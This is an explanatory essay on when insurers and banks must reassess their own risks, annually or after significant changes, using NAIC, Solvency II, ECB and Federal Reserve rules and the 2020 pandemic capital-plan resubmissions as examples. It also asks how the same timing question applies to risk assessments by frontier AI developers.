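# Annual Cycles and Event-Driven Triggers in Risk Self-Assessment, and the Pace of Frontier AI Releases

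## Risk self-assessment and the two ways of timing it

Risk self-assessment is a form of regulation in which a firm judges its own risks and a public authority, the supervisor, examines that judgment. The firm must document what could go wrong and whether its safeguards or its capital are sufficient. Capital is the money a firm can lose before it can no longer pay its debts. Insurers and banks have had such duties for years. The 2008 financial crisis gave supervisors a strong reason to extend them, because many banks had failed to identify risks that later led to losses that used up their capital.

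Anyone who writes a rule requiring firms to assess their own risks has to decide when they must do it. The rule can require an assessment on a fixed schedule, usually once a year, or when an event changes the firm's risks. This choice now matters outside finance too. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to produce risk assessments under laws and their own policies, and their models can change a good deal between yearly reports.

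### The firm's own view of its risks

A supervisor could replace self-assessment with a formula for how much capital every firm must hold. Formulas are easy to check, but they treat different firms the same way. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates insurance supervision in the European Union. According to EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), which contains its guidelines on self-assessment, an insurer cannot simply assume that the standard capital requirement suits its business. It also has to consider risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to its reputation.

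Insurance rules require a self-assessment called the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and their regulators write common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The December 2026 edition of its ORSA manual, an attachment to NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), describes a confidential internal assessment of the material risks in an insurer's business plan and of whether its capital can support them. The insurer identifies its key risks, estimates their size in normal and stressed conditions, describes its controls, and works out how much capital the risks require now and over its planning period. Suppose an insurer sells home policies along one stretch of coast and holds $900 million of capital. It estimates that a severe hurricane season would cost it $600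 million and a simultaneous fall in its investments another $200 million, so its capital would cover both. But it plans to sell a third more policies over three years, which would raise the hurricane loss to $800 million and the total to $1 billion. Unless its capital grows enough to cover that, the insurer has to buy more reinsurance (insurance for insurers), raise money or grow more slowly.

ICAAP, the Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process, is a bank's own assessment of how much capital its risks require. In its guide to the process, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) expects the largest banks in the euro area, which it supervises, to look at capital in two ways. A bank projects whether it would keep meeting its regulatory requirements over at least three years, in both expected and bad conditions. It also estimates how much economic value it could lose from all its material risks,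 including losses that would not yet show up in its accounts. For example, the standard formula makes little allowance for a bank's heavy lending against office buildings in a single city. In its ICAAP, the bank has to ask what would happen if rents in that city collapsed, and whether it holds enough capital for that.

An ORSA is not used to calculate a capital requirement under Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, reproduced in EIOPA's rulebook. An ICAAP, by contrast, feeds into the ECB's review of the bank, which in turn affects how much extra capital the bank must hold. A bank that records a newly discovered risk may therefore have to hold more capital, which gives it some reason to put off identifying such risks.

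The obvious weakness of self-assessment is that the firm judges its own work. Supervisors address this partly by requiring documentation. EIOPA expects an insurer to keep records detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate each assessment, and US state regulators can ask for the internal policies behind a report. How much further supervisors should go is disputed. In a letter included in NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, objected to a proposal that insurers break down their capital by type of risk. It argued that a standard presentation can obscure how a company makes its decisions. The regulators revised the wording but kept the breakdown because they wanted to see which risks were using up the capital.

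### The calendar and the event

An annual cycle is a duty to repeat an assessment or filing at least once a year, whatever has happened, so the coastal insurer redoes its assessment even after an uneventful year. A significant-change trigger is a duty to reassess, report or seek review when a change in risk meets a set definition or is judged significant. This duty would make the insurer redo its assessment when it starts selling a new kind of insurance, even if it finished the last one a month ago.

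The main advantage of a fixed date is that applying it takes no judgment. If a report due in June has not arrived by July, the supervisor knows it is late. A yearly date also catches slow change. If the coastal insurer's sales grow by 1 percent a month, its risks never change significantly on any one day, but after two years it has about 27 percent more business on the same coast. The date can also coincide with work the firm already does. UnitedHealth Group, a large US health insurer, told the NAIC in July 2026 that the existing timing of ORSA reports fits closely with insurers' annual risk assessment and business planning.

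Under a yearly schedule, a change that comes a week after one assessment may wait almost a year for the next. A trigger removes the wait, but only if someone notices the change and decides that it is large enough to count, a test known as materiality. That person normally works for the firm, which bears the cost of the extra assessment. A missed trigger is also hard to see from outside, because the supervisor's files show when an annual report is late but not when a firm should have redone an assessment and didn't.

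Most rules therefore combine the two. The annual cycle sets the longest interval the supervisor will accept, and the trigger shortens it when something happens. Solvency II requires both, and EIOPA calls the extra assessment a "non-regular" ORSA. EIOPA's guidelines also require the insurer's board to approve a written policy that justifies the chosen frequency and lists the circumstances that would require an assessment outside the usual schedule. This is a sensible precaution, because the firm has to name its triggers before it knows which ones will be inconvenient.

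EIOPA is revising the European guidelines. Its *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) covers 13 sets, including the one on ORSA. Hadjistyllis (2026) explains in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* that EIOPA proposed to delete about 83 of 294 guidelines on the ground that they repeat the revised framework or describe what insurers already do routinely. The new versions take effect on 30 January 2027.

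### Monitoring, reassessing, approving and reporting

A rule requiring firms to assess their risks every year is ambiguous, because the work consists of four acts that can run on different schedules. Monitoring means following the figures that describe a risk, such as losses, exposures or complaints, as they change. Reassessment means reviewing the whole judgment and asking whether the firm has found the right risks, measured them properly and prepared for them adequately. Approval means that the board, or one of its committees, takes responsibility for the result. Reporting means submitting the result to the supervisor.

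Under the ECB's guide for banks, a bank could truthfully describe its self-assessment as continuous, quarterly or annual, depending on which part it was describing. The guide treats the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) as ongoing, with continuous monitoring. Results should reach the bank's management body at least every quarter, and once a year that body signs a short statement on whether the bank's capital is adequate.

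Approval requirements also differ by jurisdiction. EIOPA expects an insurer's board to steer the assessment, challenge it and approve the results. In the United States, a senior executive has to attest that the board or a committee has received a copy of the report submitted to the state, which is a much weaker requirement than approval. Under the NAIC manual, the board may get its risk information in another form and at another level of detail.

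Suppose a US insurer sends its state regulator an ORSA Summary Report, a confidential high-level summary of its assessment, on 1 June each year, with figures for the previous 31 December. On 10 March it buys a rival. Within days its risk staff add the rival's policies to their weekly exposure figures. In April they rework the assessment for the combined company, and in May the board discusses it. The insurer files its report on 1 June. A careful insurer would mention the purchase in the text, but the figures describe 31 December, when the two companies were still separate. The regulator receives full year-end figures for the combined company on 1 June of the following year, almost fifteen months after the purchase.

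The insurer has monitored the new risks from the start and has not missed a filing date. The regulator knows about the purchase, since taking over an insurer generally requires official approval. It can also ask for more information at any time. But unless it asks, it may not have the insurer's own assessment of how the purchase changed its risks.

In the European Union the same purchase would probably count as a significant change, and the insurer would have to reassess without delay and inform its supervisor of the result. EIOPA would also expect the insurer to put the purchase through its ORSA beforehand, as with any major decision that could materially affect its risks or capital. For this, the insurer can work out how the deal would change the results of its last assessment, without repeating the whole exercise.

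### Coverage date and assessment age

The coverage date of an assessment is the date whose conditions it describes. In the example, the coverage date is 31 December, although the report is dated June. The NAIC asks insurers in its manual to state the date or period their figures represent. European insurers and banks use the term "reference date" for much the same thing.

Assessment age is the time elapsed since the coverage date of the latest assessment. It is worth calculating from the latest report the supervisor holds, because the firm may have a newer assessment in its own files. If a firm reports every twelve months, and each report arrives *L* months after its coverage date, the age of the supervisor's latest report rises from *L* months on arrival to *L* + 12 months just before the next report. With year-end figures and a June filing, *L* is five, so the age rises from five months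 to seventeen.

It can be older still. In an example from the NAIC manual, a company that has just grown large enough to need an ORSA prepares its first report for a year ending on 31 December. It must file by 31 December of the following year, unless its state sets a specific date. Here *L* can reach twelve months, and if the company files just as late the next time, the regulator's latest figures will be two years old before new ones arrive. The manual notes that oversight works better when reports come early in the calendar year.

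How quickly a risk assessment goes out of date depends on how fast the thing it assesses changes. An old assessment of an insurer may still be accurate if the insurer still sells the same policies to the same people, but a month-old one can be useless if the firm has since doubled in size.

### The events that matter for AI

For an AI developer, the equivalent of buying a rival is a change in a model, in what it can reach, or in what people know about it. The most visible such change is a public release, when people outside the company can first use a new model. A release has a clear date, which the company chooses, so a rule can require an assessment beforehand. In this respect it resembles a bank's launch of a new product, one of the material changes for which the ECB expects banks to have a process for adjusting their ICAAP.

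It is harder to decide whether an update to a released model should trigger an assessment. The developer may train the model further or change its safeguards while customers go on using it under the same name. Ten trivial updates may add up to a different model, much as the coastal insurer's monthly growth adds up to a different insurer. A trigger applied to each update separately could miss the cumulative change, which a yearly assessment would eventually catch.

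Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often begins before public release. Employees may let the model write software or run experiments, with access to systems that no customer would get. If only public releases trigger a self-assessment, the model can be in use for months without triggering one, and outsiders will usually have no way of knowing.

Risk can also change without any change to the model. A model that could only answer questions poses different dangers once it can browse the web, run programs or spend money, and a new use, say in a hospital, brings new ways to do harm. Banks face something similar when they take an existing service into a new market. With AI, though, a customer may introduce the new tool or use, and the developer then learns of it only by monitoring.

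Another trigger is an incident, in which a model causes harm or comes close to it. An incident may leave the model unchanged and only show that the last assessment was wrong. EIOPA observes that significant changes in an insurer's risks can come from its own decisions or from outside, and the distinction applies fairly well to AI. A developer can assess a release, an update or an internal deployment beforehand because it decides when each will happen. But it cannot schedule an incident, so a rule can only set how soon afterwards the reassessment must happen.

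## What is annual in US insurer and bank self-assessments

Under US insurance law, an insurer must assess its own risks at least once a year, but a state regulator can demand the resulting report no more than once a year. Large banks also have yearly duties, and the Federal Reserve does more with the results than an insurance regulator does.

### A minimum for the assessment and a maximum for the report

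The insurance duties come from NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), a template that state legislatures enact, sometimes with changes. It applies to insurers with at least $500 million in yearly premiums and to members of groups with at least $1 billion. In 2017 the Act became an NAIC accreditation standard for state insurance departments, which gave states a strong reason to enact it. NAIC (2023) estimated that insurers would file about 300 reports a year once every state had enacted the Act.

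Section 4 of the Act requires an insurer or its group to conduct an ORSA "no less than annually" and whenever its risk profile changes significantly. It does not require the insurer to send anything to the regulator. An insurer could conduct four ORSAs in a turbulent year without having to file each one.

Section 5 requires an insurer to submit an ORSA Summary Report at the request of the state's insurance commissioner, "and no more than once each year". Some accounts of the law confuse this limit with the minimum frequency for conducting the assessment. When the NAIC adopted the Act, the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2012) wrote that regulators would generally receive the reports "at least annually", which is the rule for the assessment.

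If an insurer files its report in June and loses a third of its capital to a hurricane in September, Section 4 requires a new ORSA. But the commissioner already has this year's Summary Report and cannot use Section 5 to demand another until the next year. The commissioner can still request the insurer's supporting documents, which Section 7 requires it to keep and produce on request, with no yearly limit. A draft of the ORSA manual in NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026) also lets the commissioner ask during the year for an updated comparison of the insurer's capital needs, for instance after a material change in the economy. The yearly limit on Summary Reports therefore restricts formal reports more than information, although a commissioner who relies on separate requests has to know what to ask for.

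An insurer that belongs to a group must file the report each year with the group's lead state, whose regulator coordinates the group's supervision, whether or not the commissioner asks for it. Under the model text, other states can also request the report. Under the narrower *Section 935.5* of the California Insurance Code, an insurer in a group submits the report to California only if California is the lead state. An insurer outside any group files when its own state requests the report.

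Section 9 of the Act provides for a fine for each day that a Summary Report is late without just cause, and each state sets the amount. The Act has no matching fine for failing to conduct an ORSA, though a state's other insurance laws may impose one.

### When the report is due

The Model Act does not set a filing date. According to a drafting note in the NAIC text, the date may vary between insurers because each has its own planning calendar, and a report that follows soon after planning gives the commissioner the most current information. The insurer tells the commissioner when to expect the report. A literal reading would allow an insurer to file one report in January and the next in December of the following year, almost 23 months later, because it would still have filed once in each calendar year.

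Recent editions of the ORSA manual have tightened the timing of filings without changing their frequency. In the December 2025 edition, the first revision in three years, the NAIC (2025) clarified when a company that outgrows the exemption must file its first report. The December 2026 edition, which appears in NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2026), directs insurers to meet their state's filing date if it has one. It also explains that filing early lets the regulator read the report together with its analysis of the insurer's whole corporate group. NAIC staff place that analysis in October.

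Insurers and regulators disagree about whether to set one national filing date. In a survey that the NAIC closed in November 2025, one respondent proposed 1 July so that the report would be ready for the group analysis. Another preferred 1 December because a July deadline would come before the board had reviewed the stress tests and the results. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade association, objected even to the manual's mention of state filing dates. It warned the NAIC in a letter that a state's date might not match an insurer's planning process and could force the insurer to change the period in which it assesses risk. The regulators kept the wording and left the question of a national date to drafting groups that were to start work in September 2026.

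### A calendar example

The table shows the timeline for an example insurer that uses 31 December as its coverage date and files on 1 July each year. The timeline runs from one report's coverage date to the filing of the next report.

| Date | What happens | Age of the regulator's latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The insurer closes its books for the year | 12 months, from the previous report |
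| 1 July 2027 | The report on 31 December 2026 arrives | 6 months |
| 1 October 2027 | The regulator analyzes the whole group | 9 months |
| 31 December 2027 | The insurer closes its books again | 12 months |
| 30 June 2028 | The last day before the next report | 18 months |
| 1 July 2028 | The report on 31 December 2027 arrives | 6 months |

The regulator's figures are about six months old when they arrive and about eighteen months old when the next report replaces them, so their average age is about twelve months. How long an event takes to appear depends on when it happens. If the insurer loses a large part of its capital in January 2027, the loss first appears in the July 2028 report, which gives the 2027 year-end figures, almost eighteen months later. A loss in December 2027 appears in the same report after little more than six months.

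If the insurer filed on 1 December and kept the same coverage date, its figures would be between eleven and twenty-three months old. The board would have more time, but the regulator would receive figures five months older. The insurer could avoid this by using figures from 30 June, which would be only five months old in December. The manual allows this, since insurers only have to state which date or period their figures represent. A national filing date would therefore make reports arrive together, but their figures could still differ in age unless the NAIC also fixed the coverage date.

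Besides old figures, the report contains projections over the insurer's business plan, which typically runs for three to five years, according to training slides in the NAIC materials. In June 2028, the regulator in the example therefore still has the insurer's forecast for 2028, made more than a year earlier. The forecast remains useful if business has gone roughly to plan, but after an unexpected loss or a new line of business it mostly reflects outdated expectations.

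### Who signs the report and how regulators use it

The chief risk officer, or another executive responsible for risk management, attests that the board has received the Summary Report. The executive also attests, to the best of their knowledge and belief, that the insurer applies the risk management process in the report, but does not certify that the estimates are right. One respondent told the NAIC that companies had recently sent in reports without the attestation, and the December 2026 manual now includes a sample.

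NAMIC proposed that the executive attest only that the board "is being provided" with the report, because the filing can be due before the board has approved the report. The NAIC kept the existing wording, so an insurer has to get the report to its directors before filing it.

State regulators use the report mainly to plan their own work, including how deeply to examine an insurer, what to concentrate on and how soon to begin. A company with good risk management may get a lighter examination. The capital figure in an ORSA is the amount the insurer believes it needs to achieve its business objectives, and falling below it does not by itself lead to regulatory action. A separate risk-based capital formula sets the levels at which regulators intervene.

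This gives state regulators much discretion, and the quality of their reviews can vary. The NAIC scheduled a peer review in Kansas City for August 2026, at which colleagues from other states were to evaluate how regulators from six states handle ORSA reports. The review was also meant to produce a set of sound practices for regulators.

### The yearly duties of banks

US banks have two overlapping forms of self-assessment. One is the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), which rests largely on supervisory guidance that the federal banking agencies issued in 2008 for large banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Under that guidance, the board or its delegate should review the bank's assessment at least annually. Examiners then consider the process as part of their ordinary supervision.

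The Federal Reserve's capital plan rule, 12 CFR 225.8, has a much firmer calendar. It applies to bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $100 billion in assets. Each must submit a capital plan by 5 April every year, unless the Federal Reserve sets a later date. The plan projects the company's income, losses and capital over at least nine quarters, in expected and stressed conditions, and includes its planned dividends and share purchases. The company's board or a board committee must approve the plan before it is submitted. In the 2025 cycle, the projections started from figures for 31 December 2024, so those figures were about three months old when the plans were due, half the age of those in the insurer's report in the calendar example.

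The Federal Reserve also runs its own stress test, which estimates how much capital each company would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result determines the stress capital buffer, the extra capital a company must hold to pay dividends and bonuses without restriction. The buffer is at least 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. If a company's main capital ratio falls from 12 percent to 9 percent in the test, and its plan includes a year of dividends worth 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is the sum of the two, 3.5 percent.

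Many companies with less than $250 billion in assets submit a plan every year but go through the Federal Reserve's test only every second year. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging test results over two consecutive years, because buffers had been changing sharply from year to year. The proposal did not change how often companies must submit their plans.

In the European Union, the law behind the ICAAP is Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive. It requires banks to assess and maintain their capital on an ongoing basis and to review the process regularly, but it does not mention a year. The ECB's guide adds a yearly statement on capital, signed by the management body.

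### What a fixed cycle provides

One benefit of a yearly assessment is that it fits the firm's other work. Insurers and banks close their accounts once a year and auditors check the figures, so risk staff can start from audited numbers. Budgets and business plans usually follow a yearly calendar too. Directors can still change the plan if the risk assessment is ready when they discuss it, but four months later they may already have hired staff and signed contracts. Insurers defend their freedom to choose a filing date for this reason. The argument is reasonable, though it also favors later deadlines.

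A regular date also makes one year comparable with the next. After its first filing, an insurer must include a short summary of material changes since the previous year and explain the reasons for them. The NAIC draft also calls for a comparison of risk capital, the amount needed to withstand bad outcomes, with the prior year's figure. The training slides contain an example of what a regulator can learn from this:

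| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital for catastrophe risk, before diversification | 678 | 850 | +25% |
| Total required capital | 1,861 | 1,956 | +5% |
| Available capital | 2,777 | 2,485 | −11% |
| Excess capital | 916 | 529 | −42% |

The company has more capital than it needs in each year, but the excess has fallen by more than two fifths because available capital fell while the total requirement rose by 5 percent. The slides mark catastrophe risk and underwriting risk (the risk of charging too little for policies) for evaluation during the regulator's examination. Assessments made at irregular dates would be harder to compare. A coastal insurer measured in March of one year and September of the next might look riskier only because September is in the hurricane season.

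Some insurers submit a second copy of the report with every edit since the prior filing marked, and analysts told the NAIC that this made their reviews more efficient. The June 2026 draft of the NAIC manual mentioned the practice. The American Council of Life Insurers objected that marked copies could draw attention to immaterial edits and away from significant risks, and NAMIC also asked the NAIC to remove the mention. The final manual omits it and refers only to a discussion of changes from prior filings.

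Readers can also compare firms that use the same coverage date. Two insurers that value their investments on 31 December use the same day's market prices, whereas figures from January and March 2020 would describe very different markets. Even so, ORSA reports are hard to compare because each insurer chooses its own methods and measures of capital. One survey respondent told the NAIC that health insurers' reports range from a handful of pages to more than five hundred, with little relation to the company's size or complexity. Results from the Federal Reserve's stress test are much easier to compare because the test applies the same scenarios to every company tested that year.

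An annual deadline also sets aside board time for the assessment. Directors of a large company have many things to discuss and can easily postpone a general review of risk when nothing seems wrong. When the filing date is known, the company can schedule the modeling work, the committee meetings and the signature months ahead. The respondent who asked for a December deadline described such a sequence.

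Finally, a firm with a yearly duty must do the assessment even if it believes nothing has changed, and may then find that it was wrong. This protection is weaker if staff merely update last year's document. The NAIC draft therefore adds two reviews for internationally active groups, which have large operations in several countries. The group should review its risk management framework at least annually, and people who are neither responsible for the framework nor involved in it should review it at least once every three years.

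The same survey respondent said that regulators rarely let an insurer remove information once it has appeared in a report, even if it is no longer relevant. Reports therefore grow from year to year, and companies that try to shorten theirs meet resistance. The respondent was complaining about the expense, but longer reports also take more time to prepare, so the figures can be older by the time the regulator sees them.

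## Significant-change triggers in insurance and banking, and how they worked under stress

Insurance and bank capital rules also require a firm to reassess its risks when they change significantly, even if its last assessment was recent. The clauses that require this are only a sentence or two long, and small differences in wording affect how fast the firm must act and whether its supervisor learns the result. Some of these clauses came into use during the 2020 pandemic. In 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after growing much faster than the Federal Reserve had adjusted its supervision.

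### The wording of the clauses

Under the NAIC Model Act, an insurer must conduct an ORSA at least annually and also "at any time when there are significant changes" to its own risk profile or its group's. The Act does not define "significant" or set a deadline for the additional assessment, so the insurer decides whether one is required and how quickly to do it.

States sometimes change the wording of the model law when they enact it. The Arkansas Code's *Own risk and solvency assessment* (2018) requires an ORSA "Annually, or at any time a significant change" to the risk profile occurs. Read literally, "or" gives the insurer a choice, so one that completes its assessment every January could ignore a merger in March. A regulator would probably reject that reading because it would make the trigger pointless, but the insurer could not make the same argument from the model text.

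Article 45(5) of Solvency II requires European insurers to reassess "without any delay following any significant change in their risk profile". This is stricter about speed but still sets no deadline in days, and an ORSA that needs new modeling and a board discussion will take weeks. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) gives insurers two weeks after concluding an assessment to send the report to their supervisor.

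The Federal Reserve's capital plan rule is the most detailed. In the edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) current in January 2023, a bank holding company must update and resubmit its capital plan within 30 calendar days of determining that a material change has happened or will happen. The Federal Reserve can also issue a written order for a new plan if the old plan is incomplete or weak, if a material change has occurred or is likely, or if the company's stress scenarios no longer suit its business or the state of the markets.

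| Clause | Event | Who judges it | Deadline | What the supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Act, Section 4 | Significant changes to the risk profile of the insurer or its group | The insurer | None stated | Nothing automatically |
| Arkansas version | A significant change to the risk profile of the insurer or its group | The insurer | None stated | Nothing automatically |
| Solvency II, Article 45(5) | Any significant change in the risk profile | The insurer | "Without any delay" | The results, within two weeks after the insurer finishes |
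| Capital plan rule, on the company's own decision | A past or expected material change in risk profile, financial condition or corporate structure | The company | 30 calendar days, unless the Federal Reserve extends it | An updated capital plan |
| Capital plan rule, on the Federal Reserve's order | A weak plan, a past or likely material change, or unsuitable scenarios | The Federal Reserve | 30 calendar days, unless the Federal Reserve extends it | An updated capital plan |

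The 30 days in the bank rule start when the company determines that a material change has occurred, which may be well after the change itself. If a company spends two months deciding whether a loss is material, those months don't count toward the 30 days. The Federal Reserve can limit this delay by ordering a new plan, which starts the period, if it thinks the company is taking too long.

The bank rule also covers gradual change better than the insurance clauses. A company must compare its present condition with that at its last plan submission, so slow growth counts once it adds up to a material change. The Model Act and Solvency II do not specify a starting point for the comparison, so an insurer could compare each month with the one before and never find a significant change, though a careful insurer would use its last full assessment.

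An updated capital plan must meet all the usual requirements, but the company may reuse earlier information that is still accurate. The Federal Reserve can extend the 30 days by up to 60 more, or longer if it sees fit. These details could change, because the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed changes to the capital plan rule and the stress test. In June 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) was still reviewing comments on the proposal.

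The trigger will soon matter more for small insurers in Europe. Directive (EU) 2025/2, which amends Solvency II from 30 January 2027, lets small and non-complex insurers carry out the regular assessment every two years, unless their supervisor wants it more often. They must still reassess without delay after a significant change, but an insurer that misses a trigger may not have another scheduled assessment for almost two years.

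### A duty to reassess without a duty to report

The Model Act's trigger covers only the ORSA, not the Summary Report, so a US insurer may have to reassess its risks without having to tell anyone the result. The Act does not require insurers to submit a report whenever their risk profile changes significantly, although Mondaq's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act*, an article on a legal news site, described the trigger that way.

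Suppose three firms each suffer a large loss on 10 September 2027 and recognize that day that it is significant. A US bank holding company must deliver a new capital plan by 10 October. A European insurer starts work at once and takes ten weeks to model the loss and obtain its board's approval. It finishes on 19 November, so its report is due by 3 December. A US insurer that files every July does the same work in the same ten weeks, but its regulator may not receive a Summary Report that reflects the work until 1 July 2028, almost ten months after the loss. The regulator will learn of the loss much sooner from the insurer's ordinary financial statements, and it can ask for the new assessment if it knows that one exists.

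Solvency II closes this gap by requiring insurers to report the results of every ORSA to their supervisors, whether or not it was scheduled. The same applies to groups. According to a table of reporting duties in EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015), the parent company sends its group report to the group's supervisor whenever it performs an ORSA. If the group has permission to cover several subsidiaries in one document, every supervisor concerned receives that document after regular and non-regular assessments alike.

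European supervisors can also find triggers that an insurer missed. Article 312 of the European Commission regulation, as first adopted, requires a broad supervisory report on the whole business at least every three years. In other years, the insurer must still report any material changes in its business, governance, risk profile or capital, and briefly explain their causes and effects, within 14 weeks of the end of the financial year. If the European insurer in the example had wrongly decided in September that its loss was not significant, it would have had to describe the loss by 7 April 2028. The supervisor could then ask why the insurer had not carried out a non-regular ORSA in the autumn.

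One argument for the American approach is that an insurer that must file every reassessment has a reason to classify fewer changes as significant, because each one brings a formal report and probably questions from the regulator. If the work stays internal, risk staff can run an extra assessment with little extra work and express doubts in it. But missed triggers become even harder to see, since an insurer that always reassesses after a change and one that never does may both file just one report a year.

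The Model Act gives the commissioner one trigger, which applies to insurers normally too small to need an ORSA. The commissioner may require such an insurer to conduct an ORSA and file the report if its capital has fallen to a level at which state law requires corrective action, if its financial condition is hazardous, or if it otherwise looks troubled. The report helps regulators understand a company already in difficulty, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

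### Making "significant" operational

An insurer's staff need some idea of what counts as "significant" to apply the word consistently. EIOPA requires insurers to have a written policy, which pushes them to settle this in advance. Its examples of changes that may qualify include starting a new line of business, transferring a portfolio of policies, making major changes to reinsurance or the investment mix, changing the internal model that calculates capital, and altering the board's risk limits.

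Nearly all of these are the insurer's own decisions. They are convenient triggers because somebody has to approve each one, and the approval form can include a question about the ORSA. For an acquisition, the policy might require a reassessment if the purchase would add more than 10 percent to the insurer's premiums, and the deal team would know months ahead whether it would.

Outside events need a different kind of trigger, usually a numerical threshold. A common choice would be the solvency ratio, which is an insurer's capital divided by the capital the rules require. Suppose the coastal insurer has $900 million and needs $500 million, a ratio of 180 percent. Its policy calls for a new ORSA if the ratio falls below 150 percent, which would happen after a loss of more than $150 million if the requirement stayed the same. With a trigger at 175 percent, a loss of just over $25 million would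 require a full reassessment, and the board might soon stop taking reassessments seriously. With a trigger at 110 percent, the insurer could lose $350 million before it had to reassess its risks.

EIOPA expects insurers to use their stress tests to judge which outside changes would be significant. If the last test showed that a 25 percent fall in share prices would cost the coastal insurer $150 million, the insurer can follow share prices daily and start reassessing when they have fallen that far, without waiting until it next calculates the ratio. But the trigger depends on the test still being accurate. If the insurer has since doubled its investment in shares, a 12.5 percent fall would cost it the same $150 million.

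A projected fall in the solvency ratio can also trigger preparations before the ratio reaches a limit. EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the Context of COVID-19* (2021) says insurers should plan corrective measures if their scenarios suggest that they might breach their capital requirement within three months or fall below a target they have set themselves. It also says they should check whether their own risk measures and limits are still adequate under pandemic stress. A firm bases its preset triggers on what it thought dangerous when it wrote the policy, and an unfamiliar event may do most of its damage in areas those triggers don't cover.

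### The new capital plans of 2020

The Federal Reserve's stress test for 2020 was out of date before the banks' capital plans were due. According to the Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020), its staff designed the hypothetical recession in late 2019 and published it in early February 2020. The test used the banks' balance sheets for 31 December 2019. By mid-March it was clear that the economy could do worse than the scenario, in which unemployment rose to 10 percent. Actual unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to 14.7 percent in April.

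The Federal Reserve finished the scheduled test anyway, but in early April it also designed three alternative recessions. In the V-shaped one, the economy collapses and recovers quickly. The recovery is slow in the U-shaped one, and in the W-shaped one a second wave of the virus causes another downturn. The Fed then estimated how low the main capital ratio of the 33 banks in the test would fall in each recession.

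| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Lowest capital ratio, all banks together | Ratio that a quarter of the banks would fall to or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled test | 10.0% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| V-shaped | 19.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| U-shaped | 15.6% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| W-shaped | 16.0% | 7.7% | 4.8% |

In the last two scenarios, several banks would have come close to their minimum requirements. Unemployment was highest in the V-shaped scenario, yet the banks did almost as well there as in the scheduled test because the recession was short. A preset trigger that measured severity by peak unemployment would therefore have ranked the mildest of the three alternatives as the worst.

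The Federal Reserve completed the exercise quickly by making rough adjustments to the banks' old balance sheets for a few large changes, such as the growth in corporate loans since December, instead of recalculating them in full. It published results for the banking system as a whole but did not give individual banks their own results. It needed new plans from the banks to assess each one's condition.

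On 25 June 2020 the Federal Reserve ordered all large banks to reassess their capital needs and submit new plans. Quarles (2020), in *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Quarles*, described this as the first use of that option in ten years of stress testing. The Federal Reserve also made the banks suspend share repurchases for at least the third quarter and capped their dividends. Repurchases had made up over 70 percent of the money the largest banks returned to shareholders in recent years, and many of those banks had already stopped them voluntarily in the second quarter. The limits kept capital in the banks during the wait for new assessments, which made the delay less dangerous.

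The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital and Analysis Review (CCAR) Resubmission Q&As* (2020) gives 30 June as the coverage date for the new plans, but the Federal Reserve (2020) did not publish the two scenarios until 17 September. Unemployment peaked at 12.5 percent in one scenario, and at 11 percent in the other but with a slower decline. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Releases Stress Test Results, Restrictions on Share Repurchases and Dividends* gives the deadline as 45 days after the updated scenarios, or about 1 November. That was more than four months after the order and over seven months after the Federal Reserve had recognized that its scenario was too mild.

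The capital plan rule's ordinary limit is 30 days, so the Federal Reserve's power to grant extensions mattered more here than the deadline. The figures in the new plans were about four months old on arrival, compared with a little over three months for plans submitted on the normal date in April. Even so, the Federal Reserve received plans based on mid-2020 figures about five months before the next regular plans were due.

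The Federal Reserve made the work lighter than in a normal year. In its answers to banks' questions, it excused them from sending full supporting documents and from rechecking all their models. Smaller banks in the group did not have to use the official scenarios, but needed a baseline and at least one stress scenario of their own. The Federal Reserve had not decided whether to recalculate the banks' capital buffers. It said that raising requirements in a downturn can make the downturn worse, since banks are supposed to build up capital in good times and draw on it in bad ones. A supervisor can therefore ask for a reassessment without making the requirements stricter, and a firm that knows this has less reason to avoid one.

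The Federal Reserve (2020) published the second set of test results on 18 December and found that large banks had strong capital in both hypothetical recessions. Projected losses exceeded $600 billion in each scenario, far more than in June (Federal Reserve, 2020). But the banks' combined capital ratio had risen from 12.0 percent at the end of 2019 to 12.7 percent by the third quarter of 2020. The banks never came near the outcomes in the alternative scenarios. Large government support and the limits on payouts both helped, so it is hard to know how much the new plans contributed.

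The case is good evidence for giving a supervisor its own trigger when one event hits every firm at once. If each bank had decided separately, the plans would have had different dates and assumptions about the virus. Under the common order, the Federal Reserve received plans from 34 banks with the same coverage date. The case is weaker evidence that a trigger produces information quickly, because the supervisor needed almost three months just to supply the scenarios.

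### Ad hoc assessments by European insurers

Article 45(5) already required European insurers to reassess after a significant change, so they did not need an order. They had to decide whether the pandemic was such a change. For a company that insured events against cancellation, it plainly was. A motor insurer might have seen fewer accidents because people stayed at home, and its main danger could have been a fall in the value of its investments.

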